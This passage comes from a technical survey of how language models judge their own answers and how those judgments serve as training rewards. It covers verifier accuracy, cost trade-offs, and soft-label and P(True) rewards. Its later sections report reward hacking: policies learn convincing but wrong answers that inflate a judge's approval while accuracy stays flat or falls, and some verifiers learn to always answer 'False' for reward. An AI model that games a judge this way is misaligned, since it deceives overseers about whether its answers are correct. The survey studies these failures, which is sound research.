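The LaSeR paper treats a score above 0.5 as accepting a solution, then takes the harmonic mean of the share of right solutions accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected. A judge with rates of 90% and 60% would get 72%. Across maths benchmarks, LaSeR models reached 72.5% to 79.6%. The same base models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning reached 38.8% to 51.0% when prompted to check their own solutions.

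A separate 7-billion-parameter reward model was trained on 500,000 solutions from one of the LaSeR models. It scored 78.9% when judging that LaSeR model's solutions, compared with 77.6% for the LaSeR model itself. LaSeR's advantage is therefore that it takes little compute, rather than that it judges better.

Ranking solutions to the same problem was harder. The LaSeR score had an average within-question AUROC of 0.72, slightly above the 0.69 of a reward model with 72 billion parameters. The LaSeR score was also much better calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.09 compared with 0.25. In the study by Taubenfeld and colleagues, untrained P(True) placed the right answer higher in 62.3% of within-question pairs, but that study used different models and problems, so the comparison is only rough.

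Shorter solutions to the same problem tended to get higher LaSeR scores, with a within-problem rank correlation between score and length that averaged −0.42. Wrong solutions are often longer, so length is a useful clue, but a score that depends on length could fail on problems where the correct solution is the long one.

The method worked less well outside maths. A Qwen3 4B model trained on general reasoning questions had within-question AUROCs of 0.61 on MMLU-Pro and 0.58 on GPQA-Diamond. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because the model reasoned less well in these subjects and because its rewards came from a small judge model that made mistakes.

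### Judging all the candidates together

The verifiers so far score each solution separately, so they can't use the agreement between solutions, as majority voting does. The verifier in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* uses both the individual solutions and their agreement. It is a single transformer layer that takes as input the solver's internal activations for every candidate's final answer and the share of candidates that agree with each answer. Part of the layer compares every answer with every other, part compares only matching answers, and part processes each answer separately. The layer outputs a probability that an answer is correct, but this is not a P(Yes), because the layer doesn't predict a word.

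The main tests used a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and 64 solutions per problem. One control used the same layer but showed it only one solution at a time:

| Benchmark | Majority voting | 7B reward model | Same layer, one solution at a time | Same layer, all 64 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 73.2% | 73.9% | 72.5% | 76.1% |
| OlympiadBench | 48.4% | 52.2% | 46.3% | 53.7% |
| AMC12 | 44.0% | 55.2% | 51.6% | 58.7% |
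| AIME | 35.9% | 46.9% | 46.2% | 51.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 27.9% | 33.9% | 31.8% | 35.4% |

Seeing all the candidates added 3.6 to 7.4 points over the control. The lead over the best alternative on each benchmark, including weighted votes, was 1.1 to 3.4 points. There was no clear benefit with only four candidates.

The setup may explain part of the wide gap between majority voting and the verifiers on AMC12 and AIME. The system cut solutions off at 4,096 tokens and then prompted for a final answer, so some of the votes were probably guesses from unfinished reasoning. A verifier that detects such guesses has an easy advantage over voting.

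The control also shows that more samples can hurt best-of-N. On OlympiadBench, its accuracy rose from 47% with 4 solutions to 49% with 16, then fell to 46% with 64.

Selecting among candidates inflated the scores of verifiers that evaluated one solution at a time. On MATH, a small probe that scored solutions separately chose correct answers more often as the number of candidates rose from 4 to 64 (72.0% to 74.3%), but the Brier score of its selected answers worsened from 0.30 to 0.38. The joint verifier's Brier score stayed close to 0.30. These Brier scores are useful only for comparison because they appear to be double what the paper's formula would give. Under that formula, assigning a constant score of 0.76 to answers that are right 76% of the time would give a Brier score of 0.18.

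Joint scoring did not remove miscalibration. With 64 candidates, the calibration error on the selected answers ranged from 0.07 on AIME to 0.17 on AMC12.

A language model can also compare candidates without training on labels. *GenSelect* (Toshniwal, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) gave reasoning models summaries of up to 16 solutions and asked for the number of the best one. For larger sets, it ran a tournament. Choosing among 64 solutions takes five comparisons over two rounds in groups of up to 16, compared with 63 comparisons over six rounds in pairs. Accuracy was almost the same for group sizes from 2 to 16.

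They tested the method on 256 competition problems with 64 solutions each from QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority voting | 68.4% |
| 72B trained reward model | 66.8% |
| QwQ scores each solution separately | 69.1% |
| QwQ compares solutions, one tournament | 72.1% |
| QwQ compares solutions, vote over eight tournaments | 73.4% |
| Perfect selection | 85.2% |

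Comparing solutions beat scoring them separately by 3.0 points, or about eight problems. Some of that advantage may come from vote counting, because the prompt included an instruction to group solutions by their final answers, which a judge that sees only one solution cannot do. GenSelect also outputs a choice rather than a probability, so there is no score to compare with a cut-off, although the share of repeated tournaments an answer wins could serve as a rough one.

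GenSelect depends on a capable judge. The multi-sequence study tried it with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 16 candidates. On AIME, GenSelect scored 35.6%, about the same as majority voting, while the trained layer reached 46.2%.

### What the labels cost

Maths labels are easy to produce because a program can compare a final answer with the answer key. Zhang and colleagues had about 7,200 GSM8K training problems and used up to 32 labelled solutions for each, up to 230,000 in total. A small verifier that reads activations needs far fewer labelled solutions. The multi-sequence study used 64 solutions to each of 224 problems, and doubling the number of problems did not improve its probe.

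Automatic labels still contain errors. A solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and a checker can reject a correct answer because of its format. The balance of labels matters too. When most of the training solutions were wrong, the verifiers in *Critique to Verify* learned to always answer "False", which earned a high reward without any checking. Balancing right and wrong solutions fixed this.

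A trained verifier also depends on which model wrote its training answers. In the GenSelect experiment, the 72B reward model did worse than majority voting on QwQ's solutions. Toshniwal and colleagues attribute this to those solutions being different from the reward model's training data, though they did not test that explanation. The multi-sequence verifier depends even more closely on its solver because it takes that model's activations as input, and a new verifier was trained for each solver.

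LaSeR transferred better. A model trained to score its own solutions reached 77.5% on solutions from a Qwen2.5 7B model, almost the same as on its own, but it had itself been trained from Qwen2.5 7B. It reached 69.2% on solutions from a smaller Llama-based model.

### Checking solutions or drawing more

Written checks can require more text than the solutions they judge. On MATH, Zhang and colleagues' verifier matched a classifier's accuracy with 5 solutions instead of 32, or 6.4 times fewer. But it used 32 checks for each solution, 160 in total. If a check is as long as a solution, this takes as much text as 165 solutions, about five times as much as the 32 the classifier ranked.

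More generally, if a system draws S solutions and writes V checks of each, and a check is r times as long as a solution, then

cost = S × (1 + rV)

*Critique to Verify* generates 16 solutions and checks each one 16 times. If a check takes as much compute as a solution (r = 1), this takes as much compute as generating 272 solutions. The paper's gains of 1.2 and 2.5 points were over a majority vote among 16 solutions.

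*When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) concluded that, as the budget grows, the number of solutions should grow 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the number of checks per solution. If these are growth rates on a logarithmic scale, a system that doubles its checks per solution should generate 2.8 to 4 times as many solutions.

Each additional check helps less because the errors are not independent. Iyengar models this by giving each candidate its own probability of acceptance. A majority of nine checks accepts a wrong answer 10% of the time if the judge accepts that answer in 30% of single checks, but 90% of the time if the judge accepts it in 70%. Taking a majority reduces random errors, but it can't correct an error that the judge makes more than half the time.

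Toshniwal and colleagues compared checking with sampling on a roughly equal budget. They either spent every generation on solutions and took a majority vote, or spent half on solutions and half on GenSelect comparisons:

| Total generations | DeepSeek-R1, all solutions | DeepSeek-R1, half comparisons | QwQ, all solutions | QwQ, half comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.8% | 82.4% | 66.4% | 69.5% |
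| 16 | 84.4% | 85.9% | 66.8% | 69.5% |
| 32 | 84.4% | 87.1% | 68.0% | 71.9% |

Comparisons were the better use of compute in every case except DeepSeek-R1 with eight generations, where the difference was a single problem. But they add delay because they cannot start until the solutions are finished.

Verifiers that read activations avoid most of this trade-off. The multi-sequence verifier judged 16 finished solutions in 0.006 seconds, while GenSelect took about 130 seconds with the same small model. At that speed, a system can score partial solutions as it writes them and stop when one passes a cut-off. With 64 solutions written in parallel, a version of the verifier trained for this purpose matched the best accuracy on MATH of verifiers that score one solution at a time, using less than half as many tokens.

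## How is a model's own truth judgment used as a training reward?

Developers can turn a model's truth judgments into a training reward in three main ways. They can rank several answers to the same question by P(True) and turn the ranking into preference pairs for DPO. They can use P(True), or the share of "Yes" verdicts, as the reward in reinforcement learning. Or they can ask a judge to choose between two answers and train a separate reward model on the judge's probabilities for each, such as 0.7 and 0.3, as soft labels.

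Methods also differ in whether the judge changes during training. Some keep it frozen, some replace it with the latest version of the policy between rounds, and some have the judge and policy share weights, so every update to the policy also changes the judge. Most of the experiments below used a frozen judge. Nearly all of them report gains over the starting model, but much of the improvement came from labelled examples, a stronger judge or a carefully tested prompt.

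### The case for self-judged rewards

The main argument for using a model's own judgments as a reward is that checking an answer can be easier than producing it. In the number puzzle Countdown, a player might have to make 19 from the numbers 2, 3, 5 and 7. Finding (7 × 3) − 2 takes some searching, but checking it takes two steps of arithmetic. *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez et al., 2025) calls this difference the generator-verifier gap. Where it exists, a model's judgments contain information that its first attempts don't use, and training can teach the model to use some of that information when it answers.

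The method's other advantage is that it needs no labels, so developers can use it where no program can grade the answer, such as a biography or an engineering design. A model can score any answer it can read, including answers to practice questions it wrote.

How much training can improve a model depends on how well the judge ranks answers to the same question, because DPO compares pairs of such answers. In the study by Taubenfeld and colleagues, untrained P(True) favoured the right answer in 62% of pairs containing one right and one wrong answer to the same question. If developers built DPO pairs at random from such answers, about 38% of the pairs would have the wrong answer marked as preferred. Training could still help, because most pairs would be marked correctly.

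### Soft labels from a judge's choice

*Constitutional AI* (2022), a study from Anthropic, is an early example of using a judge's probabilities in training. The judge was a separate, frozen language model. Its prompt contained a conversation, two possible responses labelled (A) and (B), and a written principle, such as an instruction to choose the less harmful response. The researchers rescaled the judge's probabilities for "(A)" and "(B)" to sum to one and used them as labels to train a reward model. These labels were for harm, and people still provided the ones for helpfulness.

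Suppose the judge gives response A a probability of q, and the reward model gives A a reward that is d higher than B's. The standard loss is

−q ln σ(d) − (1 − q) ln(1 − σ(d))

The loss is lowest when σ(d) = q, which means the reward gap d equals ln(q/(1 − q)). That gap is about 0.4 for a label of 0.6 and 4.6 for a label of 0.99. With a hard label of 1, no finite gap minimizes the loss, so training keeps pushing the two rewards apart. The Anthropic researchers found that soft labels worked much better than hard ones, and they attributed this to the judge's probabilities being fairly well calibrated.

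When the judge reasoned in writing before choosing, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1. The researchers got the best results by limiting the labels to between 0.4 and 0.6. This turned almost every label into exactly 0.4 or 0.6, which preserved the judge's verdict but removed most of the remaining information about how sure it was. The benefit must therefore have come mainly from training toward smaller reward gaps.

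Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) used the same kind of soft label with Google's PaLM 2 models in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. Their judge model chose between responses "1" and "2", and they averaged its probabilities over both orderings of the responses. Human raters preferred the resulting policy's summaries to those of its starting model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a policy trained on human preferences. The difference was not statistically significant.

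That judge was much larger than the policy. When the judge was a frozen model the same size as the policy, the win rate was still 68%, even though models of that size agreed with human preferences on only 62.7% of test pairs. The large judge agreed on 78.0%. A judge can therefore be wrong about many pairs and still provide a useful reward, as long as its errors do not all push training in the same direction.

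### Refreshing the judge between rounds

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used Llama 2 70B as both policy and judge. In each round, the current model wrote four responses to every new prompt and graded each from 0 to 5 after writing a short justification. Yuan and colleagues averaged three sampled grades per response and did not use the token probabilities. The highest- and lowest-graded responses to each prompt formed a preference pair for DPO. Training on these pairs produced the model that wrote and graded the responses in the next round.

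On AlpacaEval 2, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% before self-training to 15.4% after one round and 20.4% after two. The judge's accuracy at picking the response that people had ranked higher also rose, from 78.7% to 80.4% and then 81.7%.

Most of the judge's ability came from training before the first round. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 3,200 human-written responses and 1,630 grading examples filtered to agree with human rankings. Adding the grading examples raised the judge's accuracy from 65.1% to 78.7%, and self-training then added only 3 points. The prompt mattered even more. Before they added the grading examples, a different five-point grading prompt gave an accuracy of only 26.6%, compared with 65.1%.

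The grading prompt covered relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, so the rewards had little to do with truth. Average response length more than doubled over the two rounds. Accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7% on GSM8K and from 35.5% to 31.9% on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions.

Later work tried to correct these weaknesses. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge each step of a maths solution, because earlier self-rewarding methods did poorly on maths. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes another extension, which adds a meta-judge to grade the model's judgments and uses length information to counter the preference for long answers.

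### From claims to preference pairs

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Alignment for Factuality*, applied P(True) directly to factual errors. A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, so they scored its claims separately. For biographies, the procedure was:

1. Sample several biographies of the same person from the model.
2. Use GPT-3.5 to split each biography into single claims and write a question for each claim. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" might give "Where was Marie Curie born?"
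3. Show the model each question with its claim as the proposed answer, and read P(True).
4. Average P(True) over the claims to get a score for the whole biography.
5. Pair each of the top-scoring biographies with each of the others, leaving out ties, and train the model on the pairs with DPO.

Ten biographies, with the top two preferred, give up to 16 pairs. The judge scores the biographies before DPO starts, so it does not change while the policy trains.

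Zhang, Peng and colleagues tested two judges. One was the untrained base model. The other was a version of it that they had first trained on labelled answers. They used two 7-billion-parameter policies and measured truthfulness on TruthfulQA and on biographies:

| Policy and judge | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | TruthfulQA, truthful and informative | Biographies, factual precision | Right and wrong facts per biography |
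|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, before training | 25.6% | 26.9% | 30.7% | 7.7 and 16.9 |
| LLaMA, untrained judge | 36.6% | 41.5% | 31.3% | 6.2 and 13.2 |
| LLaMA, trained judge | 45.5% | 45.8% | 38.3% | 8.5 and 13.5 |
| Llama 2, before training | 28.9% | 39.0% | 40.5% | 8.8 and 12.7 |
| Llama 2, untrained judge | 43.2% | 41.1% | 42.7% | 8.5 and 11.2 |
| Llama 2, trained judge | 44.1% | 53.4% | 46.5% | 12.1 and 14.4 |

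With the untrained judge, factual precision in biographies rose by only 0.6 and 2.2 points. The share of Llama 2's written TruthfulQA answers rated truthful fell from 50.4% to 44.5%, but the share rated informative rose from 88.2% to 94.9%, so the combined measure improved slightly.

The untrained judge also led both policies to state fewer facts. LLaMA's biographies went from about 25 facts to 19, with fewer of both right and wrong ones. Averaging P(True) can encourage this. If a biography has four claims scored 0.9, adding four scored 0.7 lowers its average to 0.8, even if all the new claims are true. With trained judges, Llama 2's biographies instead gained 3.3 right facts each, but also 1.8 wrong ones. They therefore contained more errors in total, although errors made up a smaller share of the text.

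### Training the judge first

To train the judge, Zhang, Peng and colleagues sampled the model's answers to about 82,000 questions drawn from Wikipedia and BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks. A separate language model labelled an answer correct if it meant the same as the known correct answer. They then trained the judge to prefer the right verdict with the loss

−ln σ(ln P(right verdict) − ln P(wrong verdict))

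This is the same loss that trained the Yes/No verifiers in the previous section, except that the verdict probabilities are rescaled. The researchers kept repeated answers in the data so that an answer counts for more when the model gives it often.

The method therefore uses no labels for the target task but many labels elsewhere. Training raised the AUROC of Llama 2's truth judgments by 0.04 to 0.08 on five multiple-choice benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, for example, it rose from 0.51 to 0.59.

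The untrained judge's AUROC was 0.51, close to chance, yet training on its scores raised Llama 2's multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA by 14 points. The judge may have been better at ranking the model's own samples than the benchmark's ready-made options, which were used to measure AUROC. Alternatively, DPO may have improved something other than factual knowledge, such as how the model handles multiple-choice questions.

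The study also compares judging answers with choosing one directly. On all five benchmarks, the trained judge identified the right option more often than the base model did when choosing directly, but the judge had extra training on labelled answers. The untrained judge did better than direct choice on three benchmarks, including CommonsenseQA (65.0% versus 54.3%), but slightly worse on medical exam questions and MMLU, so a generator-verifier gap is not guaranteed for factual questions.

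Agreement between samples was again a strong alternative to P(True). In one variant, Zhang, Peng and colleagues grouped the sampled answers by meaning and preferred those in the largest group. This scored 31.8% with LLaMA and 42.3% with Llama 2 on the combined TruthfulQA measure, compared with 41.5% and 41.1% for untrained P(True). Only the trained judge clearly beat agreement with both LLaMA and Llama 2.

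### Judgments as direct rewards

Lee and colleagues also tried using a frozen judge's score as the reward, with no separate reward model. The judge graded each response from 1 to 10, and the reward was the probability-weighted mean grade, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. The resulting summaries beat those from the starting model 74% of the time, compared with 68% when they first used a judge of the same size to train a reward model. In a helpful-dialogue task, the judge was an exact copy of the starting policy, and the trained policy won 66% of comparisons against it. Human raters made these comparisons, so the gain was not just a higher score from the same judge. However, the gain was in helpfulness, and the raters did not check truth separately.

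Simonds and colleagues tested correctness more directly. They had a frozen copy of Qwen2.5 7B judge whether the policy's solutions were correct and used this verdict as the policy's reward. The judge saw only the final solution, without the surrounding explanation, to make it harder to manipulate.

On Countdown, the result depended on the judge's prompt. The experiments compared four prompts, from simple to very explicit, and used a program to check the true rewards. With all four, the judge at first rejected nearly all wrong answers. With three of them, the policy later learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted, so the self-reward and the true reward diverged. With the most explicit prompt, the two rewards did not diverge, and the policy improved by about 20%, as much as a policy trained with the checking program.

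The successful prompt was developed with outside information. Simonds and colleagues revised the prompts to reduce false positives, and they used the checking program to measure how often the judge rejected wrong answers. In a domain without such a program, researchers could not tell from the self-reward alone which of the four prompts had failed.

On simple integration problems, the policy improved even though the judge accepted about 10% of wrong answers and rejected about 10% of right ones. At those rates, a right answer earns an average reward of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1. However, these averages can hide a problem if the judge accepts the same kind of wrong answer every time. The judge's false-positive rate rose gradually during training.

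For harder integrals, the model also wrote its own practice problems by varying questions from the 2025 MIT Integration Bee qualifying exam. After training, it scored 43% on the exam, an improvement of 8% over the base model. The exam has only 20 problems, so each is worth 5 points, and the result is weak evidence of how large the gain would be on a bigger test. Progress then levelled off, possibly because the judge stayed fixed.

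With GPT-4o as the judge, a stronger 7-billion-parameter reasoning model improved from 50% to 67%. GPT-4o itself scored 42% on the exam. This supports the idea that a judge can help a policy that solves problems better than the judge does, although here the judge and the policy were different models.

### When the policy is a poor judge

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Cohere, compared judges on a task where the policy's own judgment was not good enough. The policy had to follow instructions such as length limits and required keywords. Another model turned each prompt into a checklist, and the reward was the share of items the judge marked as satisfied. The reward is "soft" because it gives partial credit, not because it uses token probabilities.

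With checklists from the same source, training did not improve the policy when the judge was a frozen copy of the starting policy. Its score on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, was 73.9% before training and 73.8% after. The score rose to 82.4% when the judge was an open-weight model with 20 billion parameters, and to 84.0% with one of 120 billion. Using a program that checked the instructions exactly as the judge gave 87.2%.

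Checklists, like splitting a biography into claims, let the judge evaluate one item at a time. The 20-billion-parameter judge accepted 87% of satisfied requirements when it evaluated each one separately, but only 48% of fully correct responses when it evaluated the whole response at once. Averaging the verdicts also reduces noise. If the judge's errors on K items are independent, the variance of the average is at most 1/(4K), which is 0.05 for five items, compared with up to 0.25 for a single verdict.

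The disadvantage of partial credit is that a response satisfying nine of ten requirements gets 0.9, even if the one it breaks matters most. Averaging P(True) over claims has the same weakness, since one serious falsehood among ten claims barely lowers the score.

Dash and colleagues also tried a judge that shared the policy's changing weights. They sampled up to eight verdicts per item and counted an item as satisfied if the share of "Yes" verdicts passed a cut-off. This version reached 77.0%, but it needed labelled examples for the judge and a penalty to stop the judge from accepting nearly everything.

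Other developers combine self-judgment with outside information. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using DeepSeek-V3's own votes as feedback on tasks where no program can check the answer. It reports large gains on subjective evaluations but does not isolate the effect of the votes. *AudioRSI* (2026) trains a model that reasons about audio. A copy of the model compares each reasoning path with the other candidates, and the average result is that path's self-critique reward. The method adds this to a reward for reaching the correct answer, so self-judgment mainly separates paths that the answer key would score equally.

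### Probability or verdict as the reward

The reward can be the judge's probability itself or a verdict derived from it. *Beyond the Trade-off* (2025), for example, directly uses a trained judge's rescaled probability that a response satisfies an instruction as a reward.

In theory, it may matter little whether the reward is the judge's probability of "Yes" or a sampled verdict, scored 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No". If the judge answers "Yes" with probability p, the average reward is p in both cases. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) makes the same point about a related reward, the probability of generating a known correct answer. Using the probability only removes the variance from sampling, which is p(1 − p). The two rewards differ on average if the judge always gives its most likely verdict, because a probability of 0.6 then becomes a reward of 1.

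Many of these studies use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which can greatly magnify small differences in probability. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four answers have P(True) scores of 0.97, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.95. GRPO converts the first score to 1.73 and the others to −0.58, the same values it would produce from rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. If the rewards were verdicts instead, all four answers would get the same reward and the policy would have nothing to learn from. Probabilities therefore provide a training signal when verdicts tie, but that signal may be only noise in the judge's scores.

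Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, compared the two kinds of reward in the same training setup. The policy was Qwen2.5 7B, and the frozen judges were a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on its verdicts. Both judges saw a reference answer, so they only had to decide whether the policy's answer matched it. Su and colleagues used three closely related reinforcement learning algorithms on college exam questions from many subjects and on school maths:

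| Algorithm and judge | Many subjects, verdict | Many subjects, probability | Maths, verdict | Maths, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, 72B | 26.6% | 30.3% | 62.7% | 62.3% |
| REINFORCE, 7B | 27.3% | 31.2% | 62.5% | 62.2% |
| REINFORCE++, 72B | 30.3% | 28.8% | 61.6% | 61.2% |
| REINFORCE++, 7B | 29.1% | 29.0% | 62.0% | 61.3% |
| RLOO, 72B | 28.4% | 30.6% | 61.6% | 62.4% |
| RLOO, 7B | 28.1% | 30.0% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

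On the exam questions, using probabilities instead of verdicts as the reward improved scores by 1.9 to 3.9 points with two of the algorithms but not with the third. On maths, it made almost no difference. Su and colleagues suggest that the judges were nearly certain about whether maths answers matched, which would make the probability almost the same as the verdict. Exam answers can match a reference in many different wordings, so the probability adds more information there.

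On the exam questions, the best probability reward beat the best verdict reward by only 0.9 points, a smaller difference than switching algorithms could make. The 72-billion-parameter judge that supplied the reward also marked the final test. Its marks agreed closely with GPT-4o's, but using the same judge for both can favour answers that this judge tends to score highly.

When the judge rejects an answer, the reward is 1 minus the probability of the negative verdict, so any probability on tokens that are not verdicts counts in the answer's favour. For example, if the negative verdict has probability 0.6 and the positive verdict has 0.1, the remaining 0.3 is added to the reward, which is then 0.4 instead of 0.1.

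Giving partial credit without using token probabilities has also produced modest gains. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared a reward equal to the share of supported claims in an answer with a reward of 0 or 1. Partial credit led to slightly better accuracy on individual claims but had little advantage on whole answers.

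## Does optimizing against a truth judgment make answers more correct or only more convincing?

Optimizing against a truth judgment can do either. Training on a judge's score makes answers more correct as long as the policy's right answers score higher on average than its wrong ones. Once wrong answers that the judge scores highly become common enough, further training makes them more common. In studies that measured correctness separately, the judge's scores usually rose much more than accuracy did, and accuracy sometimes fell.

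### What the training objective favours

Under the usual penalized objective, the best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(score/β) and rescales. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) includes a short proof. Let q* be this policy and Z the total before rescaling. For any policy q, rearranging the terms gives

average score − β × distance(q, reference) = β ln Z − β × distance(q, q*)

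Only the last term depends on q. A distance is never negative and is zero only when the two policies match, so the objective is highest at q = q*. Correctness affects the result only through the score.

Suppose a policy answers a question correctly 30% of the time. Another 10% of its answers contain a convincing error, and the remaining 60% contain errors that the judge easily spots. With β = 0.1, training to the optimum has this effect:

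| Answer | Probability before | Judge's score | Probability × e^(score/β) | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 30% | 0.60 | 121 | 8.3% |
| Convincing error | 10% | 0.95 | 1,336 | 91.4% |
| Other errors | 60% | 0.20 | 4.4 | 0.3% |

The average score rises from 0.40 to 0.92 while accuracy falls from 30% to 8%. Yet the judge has an AUROC of 0.86 on the original answers, about as good as the best P(True) results on maths. After the penalty, the trained policy also scores higher on the objective (0.73) than a policy that always answered correctly would (0.48).

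A stronger penalty gives a different result:

| β | Accuracy | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 36% | 0.47 |
| 0.4 | 39% | 0.59 |
| 0.2 | 31% | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 8% | 0.92 |

As β falls, the correct answer gains probability until the policy's average score reaches 0.60, the correct answer's own score. As β falls further, the correct answer loses probability to the convincing error. The average score rises throughout, so someone who sees only the score can't tell when accuracy starts to fall.

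Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to a question leaves the best policy unchanged, so a judge that overrates every answer equally does no harm here. The harm comes when the judge scores wrong answers above right ones.

### Rising approval and flat accuracy

Zhou (2026) measured this effect on GSM8K in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*. A Qwen3 model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions, then graded them from 0 to 1 without seeing the correct answers. Zhou accepted answers graded 0.5 or higher, paired them with rejected ones, and trained the model on the pairs with DPO. The model went through two such rounds. It wrote its grades as numbers, so the experiment used thresholded scores rather than P(True).

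Zhou made the policy answer in a compact format, with its usual step-by-step reasoning switched off, so that it would make many errors. Its accuracy stayed near 20%, although the same model could solve 93% of the problems when it reasoned first.

On the 1,319 test questions, the 4-billion-parameter model's approval of its own answers rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, averaged over three runs. Its accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. Extending the training to five rounds gave the same pattern on 128 questions.

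The gap between approval and accuracy was already 51 percentage points before training, and training added another 23.

Zhou used a frozen copy of the original judge to score the policy's wrong answers before and after training. The share it accepted rose from 65% to 89% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 44% to 93% for the 8-billion-parameter model, while the number of wrong answers barely changed. Because the judge was frozen, greater leniency can't explain this rise. Extra length doesn't explain it either, since the accepted errors were shorter on average after training. They were cleanly laid out but contained faulty arithmetic.

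In a control experiment, Zhou kept the data and algorithm but preferred answers that matched the answer key. The judge's approval then stayed in line with accuracy, which rose by 3 points. With the judge's grades as the reward, approval rose by 14 points and accuracy stayed flat. Rewarding the judge's approval therefore caused the inflation. But the control also shows that this short training could not have raised accuracy much, even with perfect labels.

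### How large the gap can get

Suppose a share p of a policy's answers are right, and the judge accepts right answers at a rate t and wrong ones at a rate f. It accepts tp + f(1 − p) of all answers. Subtracting the accuracy, p, gives

gap = f(1 − p) − p(1 − t)

The first term is the share of answers that are wrong but accepted, and the second is the share that are right but rejected. Before training, Zhou's 4-billion-parameter model had p = 0.209, t = 0.964 and f = 0.651, so the gap was 0.515 − 0.008, or about 0.51.

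The gap is largest when the judge accepts everything, and it then equals 1 − p. This limit must hold, because no judge can accept more than 100% of answers. It becomes a prediction only when p is the accuracy before training, which assumes that training will not make the policy less accurate. Zhou compared the limit with the results in several settings:

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Limit on the gap | Gap after training |
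|---|---|---|---|
| School maths, reasoning off | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points |
| School maths, reasoning on | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points |
| TruthfulQA | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points |

The judge can be unreliable even when the gap is small. With reasoning on, it still accepted 54% of wrong answers after training. The gap was small because there were few wrong answers to accept.

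The starting false-positive rate also matters. When Llama 3.1 8B was both policy and judge, it accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers at the start, and the gap between approval and accuracy grew less than it did with Qwen3.

The outcome also depends partly on chance. Zhou repeated the experiment five times with Gemma 3 12B. In three runs, approval rose by 16 to 21 points, and the share of answers that hit the length limit rose from 14% to at least 40%. In the other two runs, approval did not rise. Accuracy stayed close to 24% in all five.

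### Do other judges catch the errors?

If the policy had learned a quirk of one judge, a second judge should catch the resulting errors. Zhou had four other models score the 4-billion-parameter policy's answers. They had played no part in its training. These are the results from one run:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after | Right minus wrong acceptance, before | Right minus wrong acceptance, after |
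|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (used in training) | 65% | 91% | 31 points | 6 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 59% | 83% | 36 points | 10 points |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% | 38 points | 17 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% | 27 points | 8 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% | 21 points | 5 points |
| Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% | 31 points | 9 points |

Every judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Llama accepted only slightly more wrong answers, but it accepted 65% of right answers, down from 75%.

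Requiring all three model families to agree helped little. Over three runs, the unanimous panel accepted an average of 65% of the trained policy's wrong answers. In the run shown above, it accepted 55%, barely fewer than Llama alone.

Zhou explains this with a model in which every judge responds to the same signal, how plausible an answer looks. If training makes wrong answers more plausible, every judge becomes more likely to accept them, and so does any panel in which an extra "yes" vote can't turn acceptance into rejection. This conclusion follows from the assumption of a shared signal. The evidence for that assumption is that the judges' errors were positively correlated. All three accepted 581 wrong answers, compared with about 497 if they had erred independently. But 497 is 47% of the wrong answers, so the panel failed mainly because each judge accepted so many of them. The correlation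 between their errors increased the number somewhat.

Training against the panel still made wrong answers more convincing. On the 128-question set, the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and accuracy did not improve. Qwen3 14B, which was not on the panel, accepted 56% of wrong answers before training and 85% after.

### When P(Yes) is the reward

Zhou's method treats scores of 0.51 and 0.99 the same. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, kept the difference by using P(Yes) as the reward. A frozen judge read a GSM8K problem with a full solution and immediately answered "Yes" or "No". Wang rescaled P(Yes) against P(No), then used labelled answers to fit a two-parameter correction, so the reward was roughly calibrated when training began. Wang trained small Qwen2.5 models with GRPO, without a penalty for moving away from the starting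 model.

Wang tested 12 combinations of policy and judge. Approval rose in all 11 where the experiment recorded it, but no combination gained more than 4 points of accuracy on new problems at any stage. Here are some of the results after 150 steps, with accuracy measured by always taking the policy's most likely next token:

| Policy | Source of reward | Judge's AUROC at the start | Accuracy | Answers accepted |
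|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.677 | 61% → 43% | 78% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.808 | 61% → 59% | 69% → 90% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.873 | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Answer key | – | 61% → 65% | – |
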